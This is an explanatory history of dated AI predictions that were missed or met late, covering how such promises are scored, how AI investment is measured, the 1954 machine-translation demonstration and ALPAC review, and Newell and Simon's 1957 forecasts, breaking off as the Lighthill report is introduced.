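# Missed AI deadlines and the investment made on the strength of them

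## What counts as a missed milestone, and what "AI investment" measures

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the effort to build machines that do what otherwise takes human intelligence, such as translating a text, diagnosing a tumor or driving a car through traffic. Researchers have set dates for such achievements since the 1950s. Companies and governments have also set dates, and these predictions have attracted a good deal of money. Many of the dates passed without the promised achievement, but investment kept growing. Worldwide corporate investment in AI rose from about $15 billion in 2013 to $582 billion in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI (HAI).

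Missed dates don't by themselves show that the investment is foolish, though it may be in some cases. To judge that, one first has to settle what counts as missing a promised milestone and which money is at stake, since people use "AI investment" for at least four different things.

### Scoring a dated promise

A milestone is something an AI system will do, described specifically enough to check. A dated promise is a public statement that a milestone will be reached by a given time. It can be an outsider's forecast or a goal that a company or government sets for itself. Whether the milestone was reached is judged the same way in both cases, though the difference matters when judging the speaker's candor.

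Suppose somebody predicts in 2025 that computers will translate as well as people within five years. This is hard to check because it doesn't specify which languages, whether the texts are contracts or poems, or whether the comparison is with a professional translator or a student with a dictionary. A more precise prediction is that by December 31, 2030, a program will translate 100 randomly chosen newspaper articles from Russian into English, and editors who don't know which version is which will prefer the program's at least half the time. That leaves little to argue about afterwards, but chief executives rarely make such specific predictions in public.

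The forecasting website Metaculus compares the terms of a question to a legal contract. Readers should be able to agree, both before and after the event, on whether an outcome satisfies them. "When will the United States collapse?" is too vague to meet this standard, but a question about the country's score in a named freedom index in 2050 would meet it. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends with about ten predictions for the coming year. Each prediction must specify an event, a threshold and a deadline, and the wording is never edited after publication.

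Whether and when a prediction counts as missed depends on its wording. "Within ten years" runs from the day of the statement. "By 2020" could mean the first day of that year or the last, and the charitable reading gives the speaker until December 31. Someone who promises a result "next year" every year makes a new promise each time, though ten such misses look more like one mistake repeated than ten separate mistakes. A forecaster who gave an event a 30% chance is not refuted when it fails to happen; only a long run of such forecasts can show whether the percentages were accurate. If a speaker said only that something "could" happen by 2030, its failure to happen by then does not count as a miss.

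With the wording and the date fixed, a promise gets one of six verdicts:

- *Met*: the milestone arrived, as worded, by the deadline.
- *Met late*: it arrived as worded, but after the deadline.
- *Partly met*: something close to it arrived by the deadline, and some stated condition failed.
- *Not met*: the deadline has passed and nothing close to the milestone has arrived.
- *Not yet due*: the deadline lies ahead.
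- *Too vague to score*: reasonable people who know the facts would still disagree about the verdict.

A promise met late is still a missed deadline, but the length of the delay can matter more than the miss. The investment-research vendor Hudson Labs (2026) handles this sensibly in its list of 151 predictions that Elon Musk made about Tesla. One column records whether the prediction came true by its deadline, and another gives the date of the eventual outcome, if there was one. Without the second column, a delay of eight months would look the same as a delay of forty years. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that what AI company leaders expected in six months tended to take between six and 18. Most other forecasters had expected too little progress. A tally of missed deadlines leaves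 out that second error, because something that happens earlier than predicted doesn't miss its deadline.

Most disputes are over forecasts that were "partly met." In the State of AI Report, this category covers forecasts that got the event right but its size wrong, got the trend right but the company wrong, or named a threshold that the world approached but didn't cross. How much credit these partials deserve is subjective, and the choice changes the score. Of the report's 69 graded forecasts, 33 were hits, or 48%. Giving half credit for the 13 partials raises the score to 57%. The report grades its own forecasts and advises readers to treat the partials with suspicion.

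Some partial successes are harder to judge because they look like the milestone but work differently. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives the example of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi service. Passengers ride with nobody at the wheel, but remote staff can send the cars commands when they get stuck, and gig workers go out to shut doors that customers leave open. Brooks holds that this is different from the self-driving cars that companies promised. A passenger might well disagree. Brooks also has a stake in the answer, since he is grading his own forecasts and had predicted slow progress. But he has loosened the terms of one of them, so that services with remote helpers now count toward his prediction about driverless taxis in 50 cities.

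Ray Kurzweil's predictions are the clearest example of how much the judge matters. Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, described the world of 2009 in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He has claimed that 102 of 108 predictions were correct, or 127 of 147 on another count. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the book into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale. Nine volunteers who worked directly for Armstrong chose "true" or "weakly true" in 42% of their assessments, while a separate group of volunteers did so in 30%. In both groups, slightly more than a tenth of the verdicts were "cannot decide".

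Some of that gap must come from generous or harsh grading, but some comes from how the predictions were counted. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, so the sentence counted as one miss and one hit even though its only daring claim had failed. There is no neutral way to divide a text into predictions, so a percentage of correct predictions means little without the list. The safest verdict comes from someone who did not make the prediction, does not gain from the answer, and publishes their reasons.

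The clean method is to count only promises whose deadlines have passed. A promise for 2030 that comes true in 2026 can be counted as met immediately, but one that is going to fail usually can't be counted as missed until 2030. Counting the early successes but leaving out all other pending promises therefore overstates the success rate.

Metaculus discards a question as "ambiguous" when nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it when the facts are clear but an assumption behind the question turned out to be wrong. Company promises are fairly often ambiguous in this sense, because the company may be the only party that knows how much human help a system gets.

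### Capability, deployment and revenue

If the translation program passes the test with the 100 articles, it has shown a capability, meaning that it did the task under test conditions. A demonstration is weaker evidence because the makers choose the inputs. Deployment comes when customers use the program regularly under ordinary conditions, on material such as smudged scans, slang, and contracts in which one wrong word costs a fortune. Revenue comes when customers pay for it, and profit requires that they pay more than the service costs to run.

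Brooks gives each of these its own date. For a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps and clutter, he predicts a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. When he began the list in *My Dated Predictions* (Brooks, 2018), he observed that the common mistake is to underestimate how long adoption takes after a proof of concept. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), he argued more generally that research ideas, hype, large-scale deployment and change in the wider economy move at very different speeds, but people treat them as if they moved at the same speed.

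Stanford HAI reports that 88% of surveyed organizations used AI in 2025, but that deployment of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, was in single digits across nearly all business functions. Low deployment is weak evidence of what agents could do in a test.

The stages also don't always come in order. A company can deploy a service before the machine is fully capable and have people fill the gaps, as Waymo does. The cost of those people then matters at the revenue stage, where Brooks expects the rate of human intervention to decide whether driverless taxis make a profit. So one should score a promise at the stage it specified. "Our system reads scans as well as a doctor" can come true while "hospitals will use our system" fails. Investors eventually need the revenue, unless they sell their shares earlier to a more optimistic buyer.

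### Four kinds of money

AI spending is what customers pay for AI software, hardware and services in a year. The research firm Gartner (2026) forecasts that it will reach $2.59 trillion in 2026. Private investment is money that investors put into unlisted AI companies in exchange for shares. Stanford HAI puts it at $344.7 billion for 2025, counting companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. Total corporate investment also includes acquisitions, minority stakes and stock market listings, and came to $581.7 billion in 2025. Capital expenditure is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings, and includes most of the spending in the data center boom of 2025 and 2026.

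The apparent size of an investment boom can vary several times over depending on the measure used. For 2020, one figure for AI investment is roughly $50 billion a year, while Stanford HAI's current series lists $221.9 billion in total corporate investment.

Adding the four together counts the same dollars repeatedly. In an invented example, investors buy $1 billion of new shares in a startup. The startup spends $600 million of that on renting computers from a cloud company, which spends $400 million of the rent on chips.

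| Transaction ($ billion) | AI spending | Private investment | Total corporate investment | Capital expenditure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors buy shares in the startup | – | 1.0 | 1.0 | – |
| The startup rents computers | 0.6 | – | – | – |
| The cloud company buys chips | 0.4 | – | – | 0.4 |
| Sum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

The bottom row adds up to $3.4 billion, from an original $1 billion. The overlap in real figures is also large. Infrastructure such as servers and chips makes up over 45% of Gartner's total, or more than $1.1 trillion, and Gartner expects technology vendors to drive that spending. Much of it will therefore be counted again as companies' capital expenditure.

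Comparing the measures is nearly as risky as adding them. AI spending includes chips that a cloud company buys in the hope of future customers, so it doesn't prove that customers want the product, even though it is income to the seller. Acquisition money goes to a company's previous owners and doesn't necessarily fund anything new. Capital expenditure in one year buys equipment that generates revenue over several, so comparing it with that year's sales is misleading.

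The measures also differ in what they include. IDC, another market research firm, counts an application as AI-enabled only if the AI is "central and critical" to its function, according to a description in EMSNow of IDC's 2024 guide, while Gartner's infrastructure segment includes devices. Stanford HAI's private figures leave out government money, such as the estimated $184 billion that Chinese state guidance funds put into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. An announced plan doesn't belong in any of the four columns until the money is paid.

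### Why a missed deadline need not mean a bad investment

Suppose ten ventures cost $1 billion each, and each promises a working product in five years. Nine fail and return nothing, and the tenth returns $20 billion. That is a very poor forecasting record, but an investor who funded all ten has turned $10 billion into $20 billion. With a return that large, one success in 20 would be enough to break even.

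The investor does have to hold all ten, because someone who backed one at random had a 90% chance of losing everything. The ventures also have to be different enough not to fail together. If all ten depend on the same technical advance, they are closer to a single $10 billion bet.

Even a successful product can be a poor investment if the payoff comes too late. If the investor could have earned 10% a year elsewhere, the original $10 billion would have doubled in a little over seven years and grown to about $26 billion in ten. A $20 billion payoff in year ten is then a loss compared with that alternative, even though the product works and the headline return is 100%.

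The payoff may also go to someone other than the investor. General Motors owned Cruise, which Brooks describes as the first company with a regular driverless taxi service in the downtown of a major American city. GM shut Cruise down in December 2024, and Waymo now leads the business. Customers can also receive the gain. Stanford HAI estimates that the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States, meaning the value users get beyond what they pay, was $172 billion a year by early 2026, and most of the tools are free or nearly free. Investors don't receive that surplus. In the ten-venture example, the investor must capture half of the $20 billion just to recover the stake.

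Debt adds a deadline that the investor has to meet. Suppose the investor borrowed the $10 billion at 8% a year, with everything due after five years, and the $20 billion arrives in year seven. If the lenders waited until then, they would be owed about $17.1 billion, which the payoff would cover. But they are owed $14.7 billion in year five, when the investor has nothing to pay them with. Unless someone agrees to refinance, the investor defaults, and the payoff goes to whoever ends up with the assets. An investor who had used their own money could have waited for the payoff.

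Refinancing is hardest to find in an AI winter, a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply after expectations aren't met. Pitkäranta and Hyvönen (2025), in *Semantic Web And Software Agents*, include a slowdown in progress in their definition, whereas Fortune (2021) applies the term to cuts in investment by government and business. Under either definition, a period of missed deadlines is an AI winter only if funding also falls.

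## Machine translation, 1954–1966

Machine translation, the use of computers to translate text from one language into another, was one of the first uses proposed for computers beyond calculation. It is also the earliest case in which a dated promise about AI was followed by public funding and then by an unfavorable official review. Most of the funding came from American military and intelligence agencies, which wanted Soviet scientific literature in English soon after it appeared.

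### The demonstration of January 1954

On January 7, 1954, IBM and Georgetown University publicly demonstrated machine translation at IBM's headquarters in New York. An operator who knew no Russian punched Russian sentences onto cards, and an IBM 701 computer printed an English sentence every six or seven seconds. The *New York Times* reported the demonstration on its front page the next day.

The system had a vocabulary of 250 items, counting word stems and endings separately, and six rules of grammar. Hutchins (2004), in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954*, reconstructed how the rules worked. One of them chose between two translations of a word. The program split the Russian word *ugla* into a stem, *ugl-*, and an ending, *-a*. The dictionary gave two English equivalents for the stem, "coal" and "angle", and a code that made the program check the next item for a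 second code. If the second code was 221, the program chose the first equivalent, and if it was 222, the second. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the computer printed "angle". After the ending *-ya*, it would have printed "coal".

This was less impressive than it looked. Russian has separate words for angle and coal, with different endings. They became ambiguous only because the linguists had cut the endings off, and the rule restored the distinction. The rules could examine only neighboring items, choose between at most two translations and swap only adjacent words.

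Léon Dostert, who headed Georgetown's language institute, and the linguist Paul Garvin picked the sentences to suit the rules. There were more than sixty, mostly about organic chemistry and built on a few patterns, such as "They prepare TNT out of coal" and "TNT is prepared out of coal". About twenty covered other topics, and journalists liked to quote these ("Vladimir appears for work late in the morning"). None was a question or contained a negation or a subordinate clause. Hutchins concludes that the program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same patterns, given a larger dictionary. But for the general sentences, the team had written dictionary entries to fit those particular examples. The computer did produce the translations, but nobody had tried it on a text that the team hadn't chosen.

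### Dostert's forecast and the money

In IBM's press release *701 Translator* (1954), Dostert admitted that one could not yet put a Russian book in at one end and get an English book out at the other. But he said that "five, perhaps three years hence", electronic translation in important fields and several languages "may well be an accomplished fact". He also thought that about a hundred rules might be enough for scientific and technical literature in general, with the original six remaining basic.

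The prediction was hedged with "may well", and "important" fields could mean almost anything, so it was not a firm promise. It did have a deadline, January 1959 at the latest, and others at the demonstration spoke of the same period. Plumb (1954) reported in the *New York Times* that IBM would design a special translating machine, to be ready in three to five years. IBM later built four such machines, but the hardware was the easier part of the problem.

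Almost two and a half years passed before Georgetown received any public money. In early 1956 Soviet researchers had their own prototype ready, and that June the National Science Foundation (NSF) gave Georgetown a grant with funds from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The new team studied the 1954 coding for a few months and then abandoned it, including the six basic rules.

It's hard to say how much of the funding was due to Dostert. Hutchins writes that the demonstration was meant to attract money and did, and that sponsors in the following years were more generous than they should have been. But according to the House Committee on Science and Astronautics' *Research on Mechanical Translation* (1960), the CIA had been interested since 1951 and wanted a rough but usable product early. The agency estimated the available Russian scientific and technical literature at about 780 million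 words a year. Competition with the Soviet Union would probably have produced some funding even without a forecast.

The best accounting comes from ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, which later reviewed the field for the government. It lists $19.8 million of federal support up to 1965:

| Agency | Support for machine translation research ($ million) |
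|---|---|
| Air Force | 9.6 |
| National Science Foundation | 6.6 |
| Army | 1.3 |
| CIA (direct grants) | 1.3 |
| Navy | 1.0 |

Georgetown's share was about $1.7 million. The total probably overstates spending on translation research. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, points out that it includes linguistics projects with little connection to translation, and that perhaps two thirds of the Air Force money went to computer equipment. Subtracting these amounts leaves about $12 or $13 million.

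### "The box was in the pen"

A year after Dostert's longer deadline, no translation center was using computers to automate its work, or even planning to. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), Yehoshua Bar-Hillel blamed this partly on researchers who were holding out for complete automation. Bar-Hillel, a logician, had himself become the first full-time paid researcher in machine translation, at MIT in 1951.

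Bar-Hillel's argument rests on a simple story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader picks the enclosure at once, but a translator into a language with a different word for each meaning has to choose between them. Bar-Hillel claimed that no existing or imaginable program could make that choice, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

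Many researchers expected context to solve such problems. The mathematician Warren Weaver had argued in 1949 that an ambiguous word's meaning becomes clear if one can see enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true of intelligent readers, who know things the text doesn't state, such as that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. A program that translated "pen" as the writing tool whenever "inkstand" appeared nearby would be right for "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong for "The inkstand was in the pen", which contains the same words.

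Colleagues usually answered that one could simply give the machine the missing knowledge. Bar-Hillel called this "utterly chimerical", since it would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. Even an encyclopedia would not be enough, because people infer facts they have never stored. Someone who knows a room has eight chairs also knows it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on without end. He allowed that a machine might one day make such inferences, but nobody had a serious proposal for getting it to make the right ones at the right moment.

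Bar-Hillel didn't know how often such sentences occur, and accepted that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument requires only that they occur sometimes, because a human editor then has to check everything. Partial success was also misleading. Cutting the possible renderings of a 20-word sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty can still leave four words with three possible translations each, and settling those four could take many times the effort already spent.

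In the mid-1960s, two systems translating a list of plants rendered the Russian word *luk* as "onion/bow" and left the choice to the reader. ALPAC gives counts for three Russian articles, in which editors made 714 corrections to the machine translations, 371 of them to words with several meanings. Choosing the right sense was therefore the largest single source of corrections in those articles. The count doesn't measure Bar-Hillel's problem exactly, because better rules about neighboring words could have fixed some of the errors.

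Bar-Hillel recommended post-editing, in which a machine produces a draft and a person corrects it. A heading in his *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960) describes commercial translation of this kind as attainable in the near future. This was also a forecast, and the government's own figures soon counted against it.

### The ALPAC review

In October 1963 the director of the NSF, acting also for the Defense Department and the CIA, asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The resulting committee, ALPAC, began work in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories and published its report in November 1966. Its members included two former machine translation researchers who had lost faith in the field. One of them, Oettinger (1963), had already blamed "over-zealous propagandists" for the hope of full automation. The committee did not start out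 neutral, but it did collect measurements.

To compare quality, the psychologist John Carroll took three human and three machine translations of passages from a Russian book and had 36 people rate their sentences on a nine-point scale. The half who knew no Russian gave the human translations average intelligibility scores of 8.3, 8.2 and 7.4, and the machine translations 5.7, 5.5 and 4.7. A score of 5 meant that the reader could work out the general idea only after considerable study. Some machine-translated sentences scored higher than some human ones. In a separate test on physics texts, readers of unedited machine output worked 21% more slowly than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower.

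Machine translation was no faster than human translation, although the computer itself was fast. The Air Force's machine translation center in Ohio took an average of 109 days to deliver a document, because each one had to wait for editing and production. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that used part-time human translators, guaranteed 50 pages in 15 days.

On cost, the committee compared several ways of translating 11 million Russian words, while warning that the estimates were rough:

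| Method | Quality, as ALPAC rated it | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Machine translation with post-editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Human translators with computer-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Machine translation without editing | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |

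Post-editing offset most of the savings from machine translation. With the glossaries, the computer only looked up technical terms, and a person translated the sentences. In a German military trial, translators without the glossaries took 66% longer on average.

The committee also found no shortage of translators. The research service had 4,000 under contract and used about 300 in a typical month, and some 500 people were registered as looking for translation work. ALPAC saw no reason to spend large sums on mechanizing "a small and already economically depressed industry".

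The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so a system that halved the bill would have repaid $20 million in roughly three years. This weakens the objection that the industry was too small to justify the investment. Post-edited machine translation was a poor investment because it came nowhere near halving the bill.

ALPAC concluded that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect" of useful machine translation. It recommended support for practical improvements to human translation, including machine aids, and for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. It said that research in computational linguistics should be judged as science, without regard to its use in translation. Pierce suggested spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on this research.

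The NSF's science information office soon dropped its direct support for machine translation, and Hutchins holds that the report ended substantial American funding for some twenty years. For this reason, people often count the report as the start of the first AI winter, some years before the Lighthill report on AI research in Britain. But funding had begun to decline earlier. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, reported that sponsors had been growing more pessimistic and cutting funds for four or five years. Georgetown had received nothing since 1963. A few projects continued after the report, including one at the University of Texas that lasted until 1975.

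### Objections to the report

The ALPAC report angered the officials who ran the research programs, and Titus (1967) collected their complaints in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation*. The newest Air Force translations that ALPAC had examined dated from November 1964, two years before publication, and the officials said the system had improved since. They also disputed that there was a surplus of translators. The people registered for work included freelancers who couldn't take full-time jobs and bilingual people whom nobody had tested on technical material. The Air Force had advertised nationwide for two technical translators and failed to find them.

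A better counterexample came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, where 16 to 20 scientists regularly read Russian papers in unedited machine translation. A laboratory official told Nelson that the machine translations were no cheaper than human ones and that nobody was "raving about the grammatical beauty", but that they arrived much sooner. The example involved very few people, but a specialist can get a lot out of a bad translation, and ALPAC's quality averages didn't measure how useful a quick, rough version was to such a reader.

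Hutchins agrees with the committee that the quality was poor and the returns disappointing. But he faults it for comparing the new systems, which worked on unprepared texts, unfavorably with the 1954 system, which had been built to translate the sentences it was shown. He also faults it for considering only the needs of American scientists and agencies reading Russian, ignoring business and the rest of the world.

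The report contains a hint of that wider demand. One government program that supplied free translations received five times as many requests as it could fill. ALPAC dismissed this on the grounds that demand for almost anything free is insatiable. That is a fair reason not to call it a shortage, but the unmet requests also suggest that many more people would use translation if it cost next to nothing.

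Thirteen years after the demonstration, Georgetown responded with another forecast. R. Ross Macdonald, who now directed the project, told Nelson that "freely usable machine translation" would be available within four to five years. As Titus reported it, the forecast depended on a group like Georgetown's receiving $150,000 a year, so it was arguably never tested.

### When usable translation arrived

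Systems built on hand-written rules did improve. Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, developed one called Systran, and in 1997 the search engine AltaVista began offering Systran's translations free on the web. They were often clumsy but gave ordinary readers the gist of a foreign-language page.

The larger advance came when researchers stopped writing the rules by hand. Around 1990, IBM researchers used the bilingual proceedings of the Canadian parliament to have a computer estimate which English words tend to correspond to which French ones. Google launched a free service based on such statistics in 2006. Ten years later it began replacing the statistical method with neural networks, which learn from huge numbers of translated sentences and use the whole sentence to choose each word. Fluent general translation between major languages dates from about then.

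Dostert's forecast was met late, and how late depends on the standard. Oak Ridge had rough Russian-to-English translation within a few years of Dostert's outer date, January 1959. Free translation for the general public came 38 years after that date, and fluent translation about 57 years after it. Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of 1960 but wrong that no imaginable program could tell which kind of pen the toy box was in. Today's language models usually can. They learned enough about boxes and pens from their training text, without anyone writing them a universal encyclopedia.

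## Newell and Simon's ten-year predictions and the verdicts of the 1970s

On November 14, 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech in Pittsburgh to the Operations Research Society of America, whose members used mathematics to schedule factories and manage stocks. Simon, an economist and political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had prepared it with Allen Newell of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force. In the published version, Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years:

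- a digital computer would be the world chess champion, unless the rules kept it out;
- a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem;
- a computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value;
- most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs.

The ten years ended in November 1967, or early in 1968 counting from publication. Simon also told the audience that there were already "machines that think, that learn, and that create", and that "in a visible future" they would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this broader prediction. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. Simon and Newell (1958) replied in a *Letter to the Editor*, first summarizing his complaint that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible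 and sensationalist.

### The Logic Theorist

Operations research dealt with well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure. Most of an executive's problems are not well structured. Simon gave the example of drafting a sick-leave policy, which requires finding words rather than calculating numbers. He and Newell believed they had begun to understand how people solve such problems and could program a computer to do the same.

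Their main evidence was the Logic Theorist, a program they had written with Cliff Shaw to find proofs in formal logic. It proved, for example, that if p implies not-p, then p is false. The program had an axiom, "if A or A, then A", and could replace A with any expression. Replacing A with "not-p" gives "if not-p or not-p, then not-p". In this system "p implies q" is shorthand for "not-p or q", so the program could rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

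When no single substitution worked, the program reasoned backward. To prove C, it looked for a known statement of the form "B implies C" and then tried to prove B. Each step could offer several candidates for B, so the possible proofs branched like a tree. The Logic Theorist chose among the branches with heuristics, rules of thumb that usually shorten a search but are not guaranteed to work. For instance, it tried only known theorems that resembled the target in form. It proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on logic.

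The rest of the evidence was weaker. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, quotes Simon's list: a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, one that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", several that could play chess at a rudimentary level, and a computer in Illinois that composed counterpoint. Simon warned that successful programs of this kind were "still very few". The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon later wrote took more than an hour over each move, according to Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers.

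### Why search fails on large problems

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, had recommended chess as a test because its rules and goal are sharply defined and people generally believe that playing it well takes thought. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, and each allows the opponent about 30 replies, so looking n turns ahead (counting each player's move as one turn) means examining about 30^n positions. The times below assume a computer that examines a million positions a second, far faster than any machine of 1957.

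| Turns ahead | Positions | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | Under a thousandth of a second |
| 4 | 810,000 | 0.8 seconds |
| 6 | 729 million | 12 minutes |
| 8 | 656 billion | 7.6 days |
| 10 | 590 trillion | 19 years |

Two more turns multiply the work by 900, so a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two turns further ahead. Serious games often last 80 turns or more. This growth is called the combinatorial explosion. It also affects proofs and plans, which involve many steps with several options at each.

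Heuristics greatly reduce the search. If a program considers only the five most promising moves in each position, looking eight turns ahead takes 5^8 positions, or about 390,000, instead of 656 billion. But the number still multiplies by five at every turn, and the program has to choose the right five. If it discards a winning sacrifice, running faster will not help it find the move. On a small problem with only 900 positions to examine, a program can succeed with bad heuristics or none, so its success is little evidence of how it will do on a problem a billion times larger.

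### How the four predictions turned out

No computer was close to winning the world chess championship in 1967. In August 1968 John McCarthy, another founder of AI research, told the Scottish champion David Levy that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy bet against it and won in 1978. On May 11, 1997, as Hoekenga recounts in *Mind over Machine*, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. Newell and Simon's prediction had come true about 29 and a half years late.

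Most people took the prediction to mean that a computer would beat the best human player, and one did. Sullivan pointed out in a mailing-list message, *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* (1997), that the match was not for the official title. One could argue, pedantically, that the prediction never applied, because only people compete for that title and so the rules kept the computer out.

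*The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997) contains two essays that disagree about how Deep Blue won. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan credited brute calculation, at 200 million positions a second. Simon and the computer scientist Toshinori Munakata replied, in effect, that speed couldn't explain the improvement since Deep Blue's match against Kasparov the year before, because the machine had become only twice as fast. After it discarded the moves not worth examining, about four or five remained at each turn, so doubling the speed let it search less than one turn further ahead. Yet grandmasters saw a clear change in its play, which Simon and Munakata attributed to better chess knowledge.

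Simon had a stake in that answer because he had argued in 1957 for search guided by knowledge. The arithmetic supports it as an explanation of one year's improvement, but Deep Blue was still not much like a human player. By Simon and Munakata's own figures, the machine examined about 18 billion positions in three minutes, far faster than any computer of 1967 could have, while a person almost certainly considers no more than 1,000 branches.

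The date when the theorem prediction came true depends on what counts as important and on how much of the discovery the computer must make itself. In 1976 mathematicians used a computer to check the many cases in their proof that four colors suffice for any map, but people had devised the argument. Sullivan's best candidate was the Robbins problem, a question about the axioms of algebra that had been open for some 60 years when a program at Argonne National Laboratory solved it in 1996. The program found only the proof, however, because Herbert Robbins had posed the question. The famous problems that AI proved in 2026 are undoubtedly important. The prediction came true 29 years late if the Robbins proof counts, and nearly 60 years late if only the 2026 proofs do. If the machine must also think of the question, one could argue for an even later date.

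The music prediction is too vague to score, because Simon and Newell didn't say how many critics had to agree or what "considerable" meant. Simon said in 1957 that "a competent judge" already found the Illinois computer's music aesthetically interesting, so on a loose reading the prediction was nearly fulfilled when it was made. In the 1990s an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for genuine Bach, but those listeners were not a panel of critics.

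Psychologists did take up computer models, but by 1967 these were nowhere near "most theories", so that prediction was not met. It is hard to say whether it ever came true, because the clause about qualitative statements could be stretched to cover any theory that describes the mind as processing information. In a remark quoted by Gigerenzer and Goldstein, Simon rejected the view that the computer is only a metaphor for the mind, and held that programs simulating human thought are psychological theories in the same sense that the equations of physics are physical theories.

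Simon himself judged the predictions more favorably. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, reports that Simon told *Omni* magazine in 1994 that everything had come true except the chess prediction, which was off by a factor of four. No computer had yet beaten the world champion in a match, so that factor was itself a forecast, and it proved very accurate. In 1998 the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon to ask for a reference for the chess prediction. Simon replied that the predictions were "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and that he would make them again for the same reasons (*citation needed for your prediction about chess*, Rapaport and Simon, 1998).

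### "Any work that a man can do"

Simon later made his most quoted prediction, that within twenty years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do." The prediction dates from 1960, so the twenty years ended in 1980. It appeared in an essay on whether machines would manage the corporation, which Simon wrote for a volume celebrating the anniversary of Carnegie's business school. Some sources instead date it to 1965, the year the essay was reprinted in Simon's book *The Shape of Automation*. *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists the essay's topic among that book's three subjects.

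In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, a study for a charitable funder, Muehlhauser (2016) traced many such quotations to their sources and found this one less extreme in context. Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in many jobs, including work on rough ground and services that customers want face to face. He illustrated comparative advantage with computers that are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. The proportion of bookkeepers would then fall and the proportion of stenographers would rise, even though the computer is better at both jobs.

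This makes the employment forecast more moderate, but not the technical one. Elsewhere in the essay Simon predicted that machines would be able to replace people in every function of an organization in "much less than twenty-five years", and said it would be surprising if they didn't match the brain's problem-solving within a decade. Neither happened on time. Langlois does find the economic forecast impressive, because Simon foresaw people moving into design, management and personal services. Simon also thought that eyes, hands and legs would be harder to replace than problem-solving.

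Marvin Minsky of MIT made a similar promise in 1967, writing that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 30 years at most, the deadline was 1997, and it was missed. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". People often attribute this prediction to him, but it should be left out of the tally because he denied having said it, wrote a long rebuttal, and later called the quotation "made up".

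Minsky's denial is believable. According to Muehlhauser, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter also complained of imaginary quotations. The article called Alan Turing "Ronald" and described a robot that could barely get down a straight corridor as ready to explore the moon. But the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky's more cautious estimate, "four to 400 years", dates from 1981.

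Others in the field were less hopeful. At a 1961 panel, Minsky offered bets on what computers would eventually read, and John Pierce asked, "how long do we have to wait?" Pierce later chaired the committee that ended most American funding for machine translation. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% of those who answered expected machines to reach adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% expected it in 20 to 50 years, and 42% expected it to take longer.

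### The Lighthill report

By then Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, and it asked an outsider, the Cambridge applied mathematician Sir James Lighthill, for an opinion. He spent two months reading and talking to researchers and finished his survey in July 1972. The council published it with four commentaries as the *Lighthill Report* (1973), by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues.

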